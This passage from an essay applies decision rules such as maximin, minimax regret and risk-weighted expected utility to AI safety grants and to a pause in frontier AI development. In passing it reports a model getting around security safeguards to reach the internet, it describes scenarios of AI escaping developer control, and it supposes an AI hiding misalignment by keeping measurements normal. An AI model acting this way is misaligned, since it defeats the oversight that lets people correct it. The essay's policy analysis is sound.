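*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends RDM as an alternative to policies that depend on disputed forecasts. The leading AI companies have published policies setting out which safeguards they will apply as their models become more capable. Mengesha argues that these policies concentrate on preventing harm and include too little about how companies and governments would work together if prevention failed. One scenario in the paper is a model that escapes its developer's control but cannot improve itself, so that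 nobody is sure how dangerous it is.

Mengesha's main proposal is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a list of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for each. A plan would state what would cause the organisation to act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and overlaps. Organisations might also have to deposit money that they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

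Like the water agency's five-yearly checks, the registry specifies in advance what would trigger a change of course. The agency's analysts could calculate how often the checks would prevent a failure, but the registry would not include such a calculation. It could supply information that a later RDM study would need, since any model of an AI emergency has to include assumptions about how companies and governments would respond.

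Mengesha accepts that prevention still comes out ahead in expected value calculations for existential risk, but argues that further spending might do more good if it went to preparing for failures. A funder who agreed would assign higher payoffs to C, which includes incident response, but would still need a decision rule.

### Exercises in place of simulations

RAND has studied AI emergencies mainly by asking people to act them out. Girven, who helps run these exercises, reports 52 two-hour sessions based on nine scenarios, including economic disruption, cyberattacks and AI agents that escape control. He says the aim is to prepare for emergencies rather than predict them, which is close to the thinking behind RDM.

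*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) reports on ten of these exercises, with 119 participants who were senior officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons.

Exercises like these can reveal that no agency has the authority to take an urgent step, whereas a computer model might be built on the assumption that one does. But ten groups discussing one scenario can't show how a policy would perform in a thousand different futures. Nor can they measure regret, because nobody knows what would have happened if the same group had chosen differently.

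RAND researchers have also argued for robust AI strategies without using simulations. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) discusses how the United States should prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. It recommends measures that avoid strategic disaster however the technology develops and keep as many long-term options open as possible. This strategy differs from trying to win a race to AGI or to slow its development.

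Their two aims could conflict. For instance, giving an international body control over the most powerful AI systems might prevent one kind of disaster while closing off options for national governments. Analysts using RDM would try to show how much of one aim a government would have to give up for the other, and in which futures.

### "No-regrets" actions

In September 2025, about 80 people from government, industry and research met in the US Capitol to discuss the risks of AGI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports broad support at the meeting for "no-regrets" actions, meaning preparations worth making even without confident predictions about AI.

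The report's policy options include government capacity to test advanced AI, planning for emergencies, better ways for companies to share information about incidents, and an office to coordinate work across agencies. The report also suggests agreeing on signs that AI has become capable enough to change national security, such as the ability to automate much of scientific research.

In the technical sense, a bet has no regret only if it is the best available under every threat model. No bet in the running table meets this condition, and the Federation of American Scientists does not claim that its options do. A regret calculation requires comparing each option with the best alternative use of the same money and staff, and the Federation does not make that comparison.

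The phrase seems to mean that the actions would be better than doing nothing in any plausible future, which is a much easier condition to meet. Suppose that doing nothing would give payoffs of 15, 50 and 40 in the running table. All four bets would beat it under every threat model and so be "no-regrets" actions in this looser sense, but their largest regrets would still range from 20 to 35.

A government that can carry out every action on the list may not need to rank them. The looser sense is useful in that case because it identifies actions that people with different threat models can all support. But specialists in AI and national security are scarce, and an expert who works on tests cannot spend the same hours planning for emergencies. When actions compete for the same people, the government cannot choose between them just by knowing that each is better than nothing.

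Some of the options might also do harm in certain futures. A central office could help agencies respond quickly, but it might make it easier for a government to use AI to take power. Whether an action belongs on a no-regrets list therefore depends on which threat models people consider.

### What an RDM study of AI policy would need

The biggest gap in applying Robust Decision Making to AI safety is the lack of a model that connects policies to outcomes. Engineers know roughly how rainfall affects a reservoir, and economists have data on how prices affect energy use, but AI safety has no comparable formulas. Analysts could try a range of values for each programme's effect, but if the range ran from nearly no effect to nearly complete success, the study might only reproduce the disagreement it was meant to help resolve.

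Past data can narrow such ranges. Robalino and Lempert could discard any combination of inputs that failed to reproduce 50 years of economic growth and energy use. AI researchers could do the same for computing power, investment and perhaps the number of reported incidents. But they can't check the part of the model that matters most, because there is no record of AI catastrophes.

The people involved would also change their behaviour in response to one another. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. When participants did not know exactly how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted the group to succeed. A model that assumed AI companies would cooperate once they understood the danger could be badly wrong.

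Policies that adapt over time need an observable warning sign. The water agency can measure the gap between supply and demand. A government can count AI incidents, which would help if the real threat were visible failures. But if an AI were hiding its misalignment, it would try to make the measurements look normal, so a policy that waited for a warning could fail in the futures where it was most needed.

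A narrower study would be more practical. Analysts could model how quickly news of a serious AI incident would reach the authorities under different reporting laws. They could vary the share of companies that comply from 0 to 100 percent, as RAND did with the compensation Congress might pay. The results could help a government choose between reporting laws, or a funder choose between versions of C. To compare C with A, the funder would still need an estimate of how much research on detecting hidden goals reduces the risk.

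## How far credences and rules each change the ranking

The running table has led to a different choice under each of four rules.

| Rule | Choice | Deciding figure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, with credences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 | B | Overall chance of avoiding catastrophe of 66.5 percent |
| Maximin | A | Worst payoff of 40 |
| Minimax regret | C | Largest regret of 20 |
| Satisficing with a standard of 65 | D | Meets the standard under two threat models |

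Changing the credences can move the choice as well, even if the rule stays the same.

### Changing the credences

Suppose the funder uses expected value and changes only the credence in hidden misalignment, keeping the other two in the ratio 5 to 3.

| Credence in hidden misalignment | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51.5 | 66.5 | 64 | 60.5 | B |
| 0.5 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 51.3 | 45.3 | C |
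| 0.8 | 42.9 | 31.6 | 38.5 | 30.1 | A |

B is best below 0.36, C from 0.36 to 0.64, and A above 0.64. D is never best, because it equals B under hidden misalignment and has a lower average than B across the other two threat models.

If the funder keeps credence in hidden misalignment at 0.2 and moves just over 0.1 from visible failures to gradual loss of human influence, credence in gradual loss passes 0.4 and D overtakes B. Moving the grant from B to C requires credence in hidden misalignment to rise by 0.16. Experts' estimates of the overall probability of catastrophe differ by far more than these amounts, so ordinary differences of opinion could explain most disputes among supporters of B, C and D.

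Support for A is harder to explain by credences alone. A has the highest expected value only if the funder's credence in hidden misalignment is at least 0.61, no matter how the funder divides the rest. Someone who backs A with a lower credence must be using another rule or a different payoff table.

### Reading beliefs from choices

If the other credences are in the ratio 5 to 3, a funder who uses maximin acts here as if their credence in hidden misalignment were above 0.64. That figure helps colleagues see how much the funder gives up by being cautious. But it describes only one choice from one table, and it would be misleading to treat it as the funder's actual credence.

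If researchers found strong evidence that AIs rarely hide their goals, a funder who really had a credence of 0.7 would lower it and might switch to C or B. The maximin funder would stay with A unless the evidence removed hidden misalignment from the list. Adding the nearly hopeless threat model would switch the maximin choice to B but have little effect on a choice by expected value.

A critic who mistakes a funder's decision rule for a belief will collect evidence that AIs are honest, but that evidence won't change the grant. Asking the funder what finding would change it would be quicker.

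### Between the average and the worst case

Many people want to give the worst case extra weight without ignoring everything else. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by a weighted average of its worst and best payoffs:

H(b) = α × worst payoff + (1 − α) × best payoff

When α is 1, this rule is the same as maximin. In the running table, the scores are 60 − 20α for A, 95 − 75α for B, 80 − 50α for C and 80 − 60α for D. B ranks first when α is below 0.6, C when α is between 0.6 and about 0.67, and A when α is above that.

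C's range is narrow because the rule ignores every payoff between the best and the worst. C's payoff of 60 under gradual loss of human influence could be anything from 30 to 80 without changing C's score. A funder would also probably struggle to defend a weight of 0.63 to a colleague who preferred 0.7. Adding the nearly hopeless threat model makes B win at every weight, because B would then have the highest minimum payoff and the highest maximum payoff.

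Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of each bet's worst and best payoffs. A funder with credences could replace the best payoff with the expected value. Using the original credences, C then wins if the weight on the worst payoff is between 0.2 and about 0.56, a much wider range. B wins at lower weights and A at higher ones.

Buchak's rule, known as *risk-weighted expected utility*, takes account of every payoff. Order a bet's payoffs from worst to best, u₁ to uₙ, and let Pᵢ be the chance of getting at least uᵢ. The score is:

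REU(b) = u₁ + Σ r(Pᵢ) × (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁), summed from i = 2 to n

The function r expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the score is the expected value.

With the original credences, B pays at least 20 for certain, at least 50 with a chance of 0.8, and 95 with a chance of 0.5. If r(p) = p², its score is:

20 + 0.8² × (50 − 20) + 0.5² × (95 − 50) = 20 + 19.2 + 11.25 = 50.45

This leaves B behind C, which scores 54.2.

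C wins if r raises probabilities to any power between about 1.3 and 4.2, not only when it squares them. B wins below that range and A wins above it. At a power of 1.3, an even chance of gaining 100 points is worth about 40 points for certain, so even mild caution is enough to move the grant from B to C. At 4.2, the same chance is worth only about 5 points.

Caution of this kind can also favour splitting the money. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving?* argues that avoiding risk and disliking unknown probabilities can each be a good reason to divide donations among charities. With squared probabilities, the best split in the running table puts about 43 percent into C and 57 percent into D, and scores 54.5, barely above the 54.2 for C alone. The gain comes from combining bets that are strong under different threat models. Splitting between B and C would bring no such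 gain, because both do worst under hidden misalignment and best under visible failures.

### Failing to help and failing to prevent the worst

Two people can both call themselves risk-averse and want opposite things. Someone averse to bad outcomes wants to help where the world might otherwise go most wrong, while someone averse to making no difference wants to avoid spending money that achieves nothing or does harm.

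Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an AI catastrophe is coming. The future is worth 0 if it comes and 100 if it does not. A safety programme would raise the value from 0 to 12 if a catastrophe were coming, but achieve nothing otherwise. A health programme would raise the value from 100 to 102, but a catastrophe would wipe out its benefits. The safety programme has the higher expected gain, 2.4 points compared with 1.6.

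| | Safety programme | Health programme |
|---|---|---|
| Squared probabilities applied to how the future turns out | 12 + 0.8² × 88 = 68.3 | 0.8² × 102 = 65.3 |
| Squared probabilities applied to the difference the money makes | 0.2² × 12 = 0.48 | 0.8² × 2 = 1.28 |

Both rows use the same facts and the same degree of caution, but they differ in what the caution is about. Someone who is cautious about how the future turns out would rank the safety programme higher because it helps in the worse case, while someone who is cautious about whether they make a difference would rank the health programme higher because it probably will make one.

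Counting only the difference a programme makes can lead to choices that look perverse to someone who cares about the outcome. Suppose that without either of two programmes, the world will be worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The first programme adds 10 either way, so the world ends up at 20 or 10. The second adds nothing after heads and 22 after tails, so the world ends up at 10 or 22. Both give an even chance of 10, but the second gives an even chance of 22 rather than 20. Yet someone who applies squared probabilities to the differences scores the first programme at 10 and the second at 5.5. Greaves and her colleagues have used a case like this to argue that such preferences are inconsistent with pure benevolence.

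A donor could answer that they know far more about what their money will do than about how the world will go, and that avoiding waste is a sensible working rule. But the rule may recommend doing nothing. *Better difference-making views* points out that almost any action could backfire, including through remote side effects nobody can foresee. If a grant is equally likely to cause or prevent a harm of 100, its average effect is zero. With squared probabilities, its score is −100 + 0.5² × 200 = −50, so the rule prefers doing nothing, which scores zero. This is a serious problem for applying the rule to AI safety research, which could speed up dangerous development.

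### Risk attitudes across causes

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (Laura Duffy, 2023) compares existential risk reduction with animal welfare and global health under several kinds of risk aversion. Its existential risk projects are hypothetical and not specific to AI. A higher-risk project has larger expected effects than a lower-risk one, but is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire.

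Duffy used Buchak's rule for aversion to bad outcomes. For aversion to making no difference, she used two rules that give credit only when a project prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. One applies Buchak's method to the difference made. The other, *weighted linear utility*, gives more weight to larger harms. Another model gives credit for lowering the probability of catastrophe and puts extra weight on the less favourable estimates of that reduction.

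The scores below are in powers of ten per $1,000. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit, and −5 means harm greater than 100,000 units. Units can differ between columns, so scores are best compared within a column. For existential risk projects, the table shows versions whose effects last between 10,000 and 100,000 years.

| Project | Expected value | Averse to bad outcomes | Averse to not preventing a catastrophe | Averse to not lowering the risk |
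|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk existential risk project | 5 | 4 | −5 | −5 |
| Lower-risk existential risk project | 4 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
| Campaigns for cage-free hens | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Malaria prevention | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The higher-risk project comes first in two columns and is worse than doing nothing in the other two. The lower-risk project fails only if the funder counts nothing but preventing an actual catastrophe as a result. The running table is closer to the last column, because it includes a higher chance of avoiding catastrophe as a benefit in itself.

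A slight aversion to making no difference is enough to change the ranking. A risk-neutral person values a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 people the same as saving 10 for certain. According to Rethink Priorities, someone who needs a 3 percent chance before taking that gamble should fund none of the existential risk projects, if a project gets credit only for preventing a catastrophe. That level of aversion is equivalent to raising the probability to a power of about 1.3, which is roughly where C overtakes B.

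Aversion to bad outcomes does not always keep risky projects ahead either. When Duffy also gave extra weight to unfavourable estimates, the higher-risk project's score under Buchak's rule dropped from 4 to −4, while the lower-risk project's stayed at 3. A cautious funder might learn more by asking how likely a particular project is to backfire than whether existential risk is the right cause.

Many of the inputs were guesses, and Duffy warns that the results depend on them. If the projects' effects last only 100 to 1,000 years, their expected value is comparable to that of the hen campaigns. The analysis covers a single round of small donations and leaves out indirect effects.

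### The 2026 model and its AI fund

Rethink Priorities' newer model, Donor Compass, scores real funds, including one for AI. *How the Donor Compass model works* shows how the model would allocate $10 million for a donor who cares about people in the near and distant future but gives no weight to animals. The two columns below differ only in the donor's attitude to risk.

| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Score when sceptical of the best outcomes |
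|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear risk | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell (global health) | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The risk-neutral donor gives everything to biosecurity, while the sceptical donor gives everything to GiveWell. The sceptical donor gives full weight to simulated outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile, then reduces the weight to 1 percent at the 99th percentile and zero at the 99.9th. Nearly all the value of the three catastrophe funds came from outcomes above the 97.5th percentile.

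The sceptical profile can give a grant a negative score even when the most likely outcome is no effect, because the profile discounts extreme benefits and leaves extreme harms at full weight. For example, a grant with a 2 percent chance of doing 1,000 units of good, a 1 percent chance of doing 1,000 units of harm and a 97 percent chance of doing nothing has an expected value of +10 but a score of about −9.5 under this profile. The negative scores therefore don't support Rethink Priorities' interpretation that the most likely outcome is slightly harmful.

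A donor may have good reason for this asymmetry, for instance if people who model their own field tend to exaggerate its successes. Someone who distrusts all extreme estimates should discount both ends. Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* describes the organisation's other profiles, including one that multiplies harms by five. Its *Methodology* acknowledges that the 2.5 percent cut-off is a judgement call and that another threshold would have changed the results. It also says that the division of extinction risk among AI, biological and nuclear causes is uncertain, and that small changes in it can move large parts of the budget.

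Donors who are unsure which attitude to adopt can combine the two, but the result depends on how they do it. Suppose a donor gives 80 percent credence to the sceptical attitude and 20 percent to the neutral one. If the donor splits the money in proportion to credence, GiveWell gets $8 million and biosecurity gets $2 million. If the donor instead averages the scores, weighted by credence, biosecurity's score is 0.2 × 1.12 × 10³¹ − 0.8 × 5.18 × 10²⁹, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰. Biosecurity then gets the full $10 million, because the larger numbers under the neutral attitude outweigh its lower credence.

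Rethink Priorities launched a fund based on the model in May 2026, and readers questioned several of the model's assumptions. One was that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk of extinction will fall. This assumption makes surviving the present far more valuable, and Duffy agreed that leaving out other possible paths was a weakness. Another reader thought the research team leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Rethink Priorities replied that it publishes its assumptions because no group in the field is unbiased.

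A third objection was that the hen campaigns might, by changing land use, affect ants and termites more than they help hens. The organisation does not model such effects because it considers them too uncertain. If the effects are as large as the critic believes, even the hen campaigns could be a gamble, and they would score well under most kinds of risk aversion partly because the model omits these effects.

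The replies also suggest that better facts about AI would not settle how much to spend on it. The model initially cut the estimated effectiveness of the other funds by 40 percent to allow for disruption from AI. Raising the cut to 90 percent would not send much more money to the AI fund, partly because backing long shots still requires a certain attitude to risk.

### When the choice of rule does not matter

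If one bet dominates all the others, expected value, maximin, minimax regret and Buchak's rule all allow the funder to choose it. The rules can differ only over ties. Real funders will seldom have a dominant bet, but a nearly dominant one is almost as useful. Suppose someone proposes bet G, with payoffs of 39, 94 and 79. It is never the best bet, but it is always within 1 point of the best. Maximin would still select A, by 1 point, but the funder could choose G without caring much about the rule.

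This holds for any bet whose maximum regret is small. If no rival beats a bet by more than 1 point under any threat model, no rival's expected value can be more than 1 point higher, whatever the credences. The same limit applies to the worst payoff and to the Hurwicz and Buchak scores. Satisficing is the exception, because with a standard of 40, G fails under hidden misalignment and A passes.

Of the bets in the running table, G comes closest to winning under all four rules. The figures below show how far each bet falls short of the winner under each rule, using the original credences where a rule needs them.

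| Bet | Expected value | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Buchak's rule, squared probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 0 | 15 | 7.25 |
| B | 0 | 20 | 10 | 3.75 |
| C | 2.5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 20 | 10 | 4.05 |

C is within 2.5 points of the winner in every column except the worst payoff, where it trails A by 10. A committee whose members use expected value, minimax regret and Buchak's rule could fund C with little complaint. A member committed to maximin would have a real objection, which the committee would have to discuss.

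Rethink Priorities plans to take a similar approach to its own decisions, calculating expected value alongside Buchak's rule and weighted linear utility and looking for options that do well under all three. A funder comparing AI safety bets could do the same before arguing about which rule is correct. If the same bet ranked near the top under each rule, checking its payoffs would be more useful than settling that argument.

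## A pause in frontier AI development under each rule

In late 2026, governments and AI companies were arguing about whether to slow or pause development of frontier AI, the most capable models. A pause could give researchers time to make AI safer. It could also delay medical and economic benefits, or let a less careful developer take the lead. Nobody knows how dangerous the next models will be or what rivals would do, so a government considering a pause has much the same problem as the funder.

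### Where things stood in December 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate pause, and they acknowledged that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He argued that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

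Some companies have slowed down on their own. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI says the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would not start training its next model until at least January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, calls these measures experiments rather than permanent commitments (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*).

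The first version of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

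The US government opposes a slowdown. President Trump rejected the idea in September, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes his position mainly to competition with China. His administration relies instead on a voluntary accord with six technology companies. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls by the end of January (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

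The politics may change in 2027, because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. They have promised more oversight of AI companies, but it is unclear what form this will take (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### The pause table

Suppose a government has to decide whether to pause frontier AI development in its own country. The payoffs below are invented scores out of 100 for how well things turn out. Unlike the payoffs for the four bets, they include the benefits of AI as well as the danger.

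| Option | Danger high, rivals comply | Danger high, rivals defect | Danger low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 70 | 20 | 80 |
| Continue | 30 | 30 | 95 |

If the danger is high and rivals also stop, the pause gives everyone time to make AI safer. If rivals secretly carry on, the country that paused has given up its influence over how AI develops and gained little safety. If the danger is low, the pause only delays the benefits.

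Maximin recommends continuing, because the worst payoff is 30 for continuing and 20 for pausing. It considers only the worst case, so it rejects a pause even though people usually think of pausing as the cautious choice. By continuing, the government gets 10 points more than it would by pausing if rivals defect, but 40 points less if they would have complied with a pause. Sunstein asks what people lose by avoiding the worst case, including when they take precautions against AI, and his question is worth asking of this government.

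Pausing is the better choice under minimax regret because its largest regret is 15, compared with 40 for continuing. The regrets are 0, 10 and 15 for pausing and 40, 0 and 0 for continuing.

For expected value, let x, y and z be the credences in the three states, in the order of the columns. Pausing has the higher expected value when:

40x > 10y + 15z

With credences of 0.3, 0.35 and 0.35, the left side is 12 and the right side is 8.75, so the government should pause. If y and z stay equal, the two options tie when x is about 0.24.

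A government with imprecise credences might put x anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 and split the remaining probability evenly. Continuing then has the higher expected value by 7.25 points when x is 0.1, and pausing has the higher by 13.75 points when x is 0.5, so maximality permits both. Pausing has the higher worst-case expected value, at 52 compared with 46.25 for continuing.

Moderate caution strengthens the case for pausing, but extreme caution favors continuing. Under Buchak's rule with squared probabilities, the government should pause when x is above about 0.22, a slightly lower threshold than under expected value. But if the government becomes much more cautious, the small chance of scoring 20 instead of 30 begins to matter most. With x at 0.3, pausing scores higher if the rule raises probabilities to any power up to about 3.4, and continuing scores higher beyond that.

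The choice under satisficing depends on the standard, as it did for the four bets. With a standard of 65, the rule favours pausing, which meets the standard in two states, while continuing meets it in one. With a standard of 30, it favours continuing, which meets the standard in all three states.

### The expected value of waiting

Supporters of a pause have made the expected value case with numbers meant to be generous to optimists. They compare building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at everything, by 2034 with waiting until 2100. Suppose the chance that it goes well is 50 percent in 2034 and 70 percent in 2100, because researchers have had longer to learn how to control it. A good outcome in 2034 is worth 10²⁶ dollars. Waiting reduces this by 1 percent, because in the meantime people die or suffer from things that AI could have prevented. A bad outcome costs 10¹⁸ dollars,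 which is too little to affect the result:

Build by 2034: 0.5 × 10²⁶ = 5 × 10²⁵

Wait until 2100: 0.7 × 0.99 × 10²⁶ ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁵

On these figures, waiting would be worthwhile even if it raised the chance of success by only about half a percentage point. The risk of another disaster ending civilisation during the wait would make building by 2034 the better choice only if that risk exceeded about 28 percent before 2100. Waiting would also remain the better choice if a universe run by AI had value of its own, as some people think it could, unless such a future were worth more than about 96 percent as much as a good human one.

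The calculation is much weaker against two other objections. One is that it assumes everyone waits. If the chance of a good outcome would be only 30 percent were rivals to build superintelligence during the pause, waiting is worse once the probability that they do so passes about 49 percent. The middle column of the pause table represents the same worry.

The calculation also treats a good outcome in 2100 as almost as valuable as one in 2034. Governments usually give later benefits less weight. A discount rate of 0.5 percent a year would eliminate the advantage of waiting. At 2 percent, a 66-year delay leaves about 27 percent of the value, so building by 2034 would be more than twice as good. Many philosophers reject discounting the welfare of future people, but a government that uses its standard rate can accept the claim about safety and still oppose such a long pause.

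### Growth against extinction risk

The economist Chad Jones has modelled the choice for a planner who cares about consumption as well as survival. The forum post *‘The AI Dilemma’* explains his model and extends it to cover pauses. In the simplest version, AI makes consumption grow at a yearly rate g and carries a yearly extinction risk δ for as long as it is switched on. The planner decides how long to run it before switching it off for good.

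If c is consumption and u(c) is the utility it provides, another year of AI adds about g × c × u′(c) in utility and costs δ × u(c) in lost chances of survival. The planner should switch AI off when these are equal:

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 for Americans today, according to surveys. If AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, the ratio on the right is 10, and the planner should run AI until a year of life is worth 10 times annual consumption. If the risk is 2 percent, the ratio is 5, which is already below 6, so the planner should never switch AI on.

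The length of the run depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists represent this with a number, γ. When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption always adds the same utility. When γ is higher, utility has an upper limit, and rich people gain very little from getting richer. For 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, the formula gives these results:

| γ | Years of running AI | Final consumption, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
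|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2.4% |

All three planners maximise expected utility and agree about the growth and the danger, but they disagree about how much good the extra wealth would do. As a result, one accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction, and another accepts less than one in forty. The gap becomes extreme if AI brings infinite growth, because utility is then also infinite when γ is 1, and any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable.

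AI that saved lives or increased the population would offset the risk more directly. Under a total utilitarian view, which values additional people, population growth of half a percent a year would cancel half of a 1 percent yearly extinction risk. This benefit does not shrink as people get richer.

*‘The AI Dilemma’* extends the model by letting the planner pause for six months before switching AI on. Growth with AI is now 30 percent, ordinary growth is 2 percent, and the pause lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause raises welfare only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9 percent. In the best case, it adds about 3.3 percent to the value of the future, and the losses in other cases are around 0.4 percent.

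In another version, the planner chooses the length of the pause, and each year of pausing cuts the risk by a fixed proportion. At about 10 percent a year, a five-year pause would reduce a 1 percent risk to 0.6 percent. In the original results, pausing was seldom optimal, but according to a correction in August 2025, the code had failed to find the best overall choice and some pauses were optimal.

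I would not use any of these results to set the length of a real pause, because small changes in the inputs reverse them. They do show which inputs matter: how fast research lowers the risk, how much the planner discounts the future, and how much people gain from becoming richer. The model has only one planner, so it leaves out what rivals do.

### When the evidence points both ways

DiGiovanni, whose argument about cluelessness is covered under imprecise credences, gives a pause as an example of a policy whose overall effect may be indeterminate. Safety research might catch up during a pause, and governments might use the time to prepare. But if the pause comes too early, researchers will be studying models quite unlike the dangerous ones. Companies might also accumulate chips and better algorithms during the pause, and progress could then jump when it ends. Careful developers are the most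 likely to comply, which would give reckless ones time to catch up.

Someone could consider all of this and still be unable to say whether a pause would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. DiGiovanni uses the example to show what it would be like to have no determinate view. He does not insist that this is the right conclusion about pausing.

In the pause table, the government is in this position when x ranges from 0.1 to 0.5. As with B and C, a small improvement would not settle the choice, because a better plan for using the time would have to add more than 7.25 points in every state. The government would do better to look for evidence that x is above or below 0.24, partly by finding out whether rivals would comply.

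Some of DiGiovanni's considerations concern payoffs rather than credences. If progress jumps after a pause, the payoff of 70 in the first column is too high. Minimax regret would still favour pausing unless the true payoff was below 45, so a critic who relies on this jump needs to argue that it would undo most of the benefit of pausing.

### A case against pausing from minimax regret

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* uses minimax regret to reach the opposite conclusion from the pause table. The argument starts with why countries keep agreements. A country that cheats usually gains something now but loses the benefits of later cooperation, so an agreement can last if the parties expect to keep dealing with each other. The race to superintelligence might not work this way, because once one country is far enough ahead, the others can never catch up or punish it.

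The essay adds that nobody could verify compliance, because secret work on superintelligence would look like ordinary AI development or safety research until it succeeded. A country therefore can't rule out that a rival will defect and win. If one did, the country's regret from pausing would be enormous, because the winner would control the future. A country caught defecting would face sanctions or military strikes, but the essay treats these as a limited loss, so minimax regret favors defecting.

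The result depends on how much the country would gain by continuing when its rivals defect. If that payoff rises from 30 to 90, the regret from pausing in the middle column rises from 10 to 70. The largest regret from continuing is still 40, so minimax regret switches to continuing, as it does for any payoff above 60.

The higher payoff changes the answer under other rules too. With y and z equal, expected value now favours pausing only if x is above about 0.52, so continuing is better at every credence from 0.1 to 0.5 and maximality no longer permits a pause. Maximin already favoured continuing. An expected value maximiser who accepted the essay's view of what winning is worth would therefore reject a pause without using minimax regret.

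A commenter on the essay disputed that view, arguing that AI itself might be the winner and leave every country extinct or permanently powerless. A country that defected would then lose along with everyone else, so it would have no reason to hurry. The essayist conceded that if winning might bring catastrophe, it has to be valued as a gamble rather than a sure gain.

Suppose continuing has a payoff of 90 if the country wins the race and keeps control of its AI, and 0 otherwise. Minimax regret then favours continuing only if the chance of doing both is above two thirds. A country with an 80 percent chance of winning, and an 80 percent chance of keeping control if it won, has a 64 percent chance of doing both, so the rule still favours a pause. The original payoff of 30 corresponds to a combined chance of one in three.

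If winning is worth 90, the payoff of 30 in the first column also seems too low. A country that continues while its rivals comply has an easier race to win, so it should do at least as well as it would against rivals who defect. Raising the 30 to 90 gives continuing payoffs of 90, 90 and 95, against 70, 20 and 80 for pausing, so continuing dominates, as the essayist claims. But a country that can expect 90 by racing ahead is not in much danger from AI. The essayist says pausing is dominated however dangerous superintelligence might be, yet the argument seems to work only if the danger is modest.

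Penalties for breaking an agreement could justify some of the gap between the two columns, since a country can hardly be punished for cheating when everyone cheats. But according to a footnote in the essay, the argument is open to challenge if the penalty is something like nuclear war. If continuing is worth 0 when rivals comply, because they respond with nuclear weapons, and 90 when they defect, both options have a largest regret of 70 and minimax regret no longer favours either.

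The essayist's worry about verification is harder to answer. The commenter suggested that countries could refrain from building giant data centres or the most advanced chip factories, which are difficult to hide. The essayist replied that the danger depends on how capable a system is, and a better algorithm could reach the same capability with fewer chips. Limits on computing would still make secret development slower and more expensive, but nobody knows by how much.

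The essayist also fears that a pause would favour reckless developers, because they are the most likely to cheat. This is a good reason to give pausing a low payoff when rivals defect, but it doesn't raise the payoff from continuing.

### A pause that everyone joins

If rivals face the same payoffs as the government, each country in the original table does best by copying the others when the danger is high. A country gets 70 from pausing and 30 from continuing if its rivals comply, but 20 from pausing and 30 from continuing if they defect. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each chase a hare if they doubt that the others will stay. Countries in this position need assurance that the others will pause more than they need the threat of punishment.

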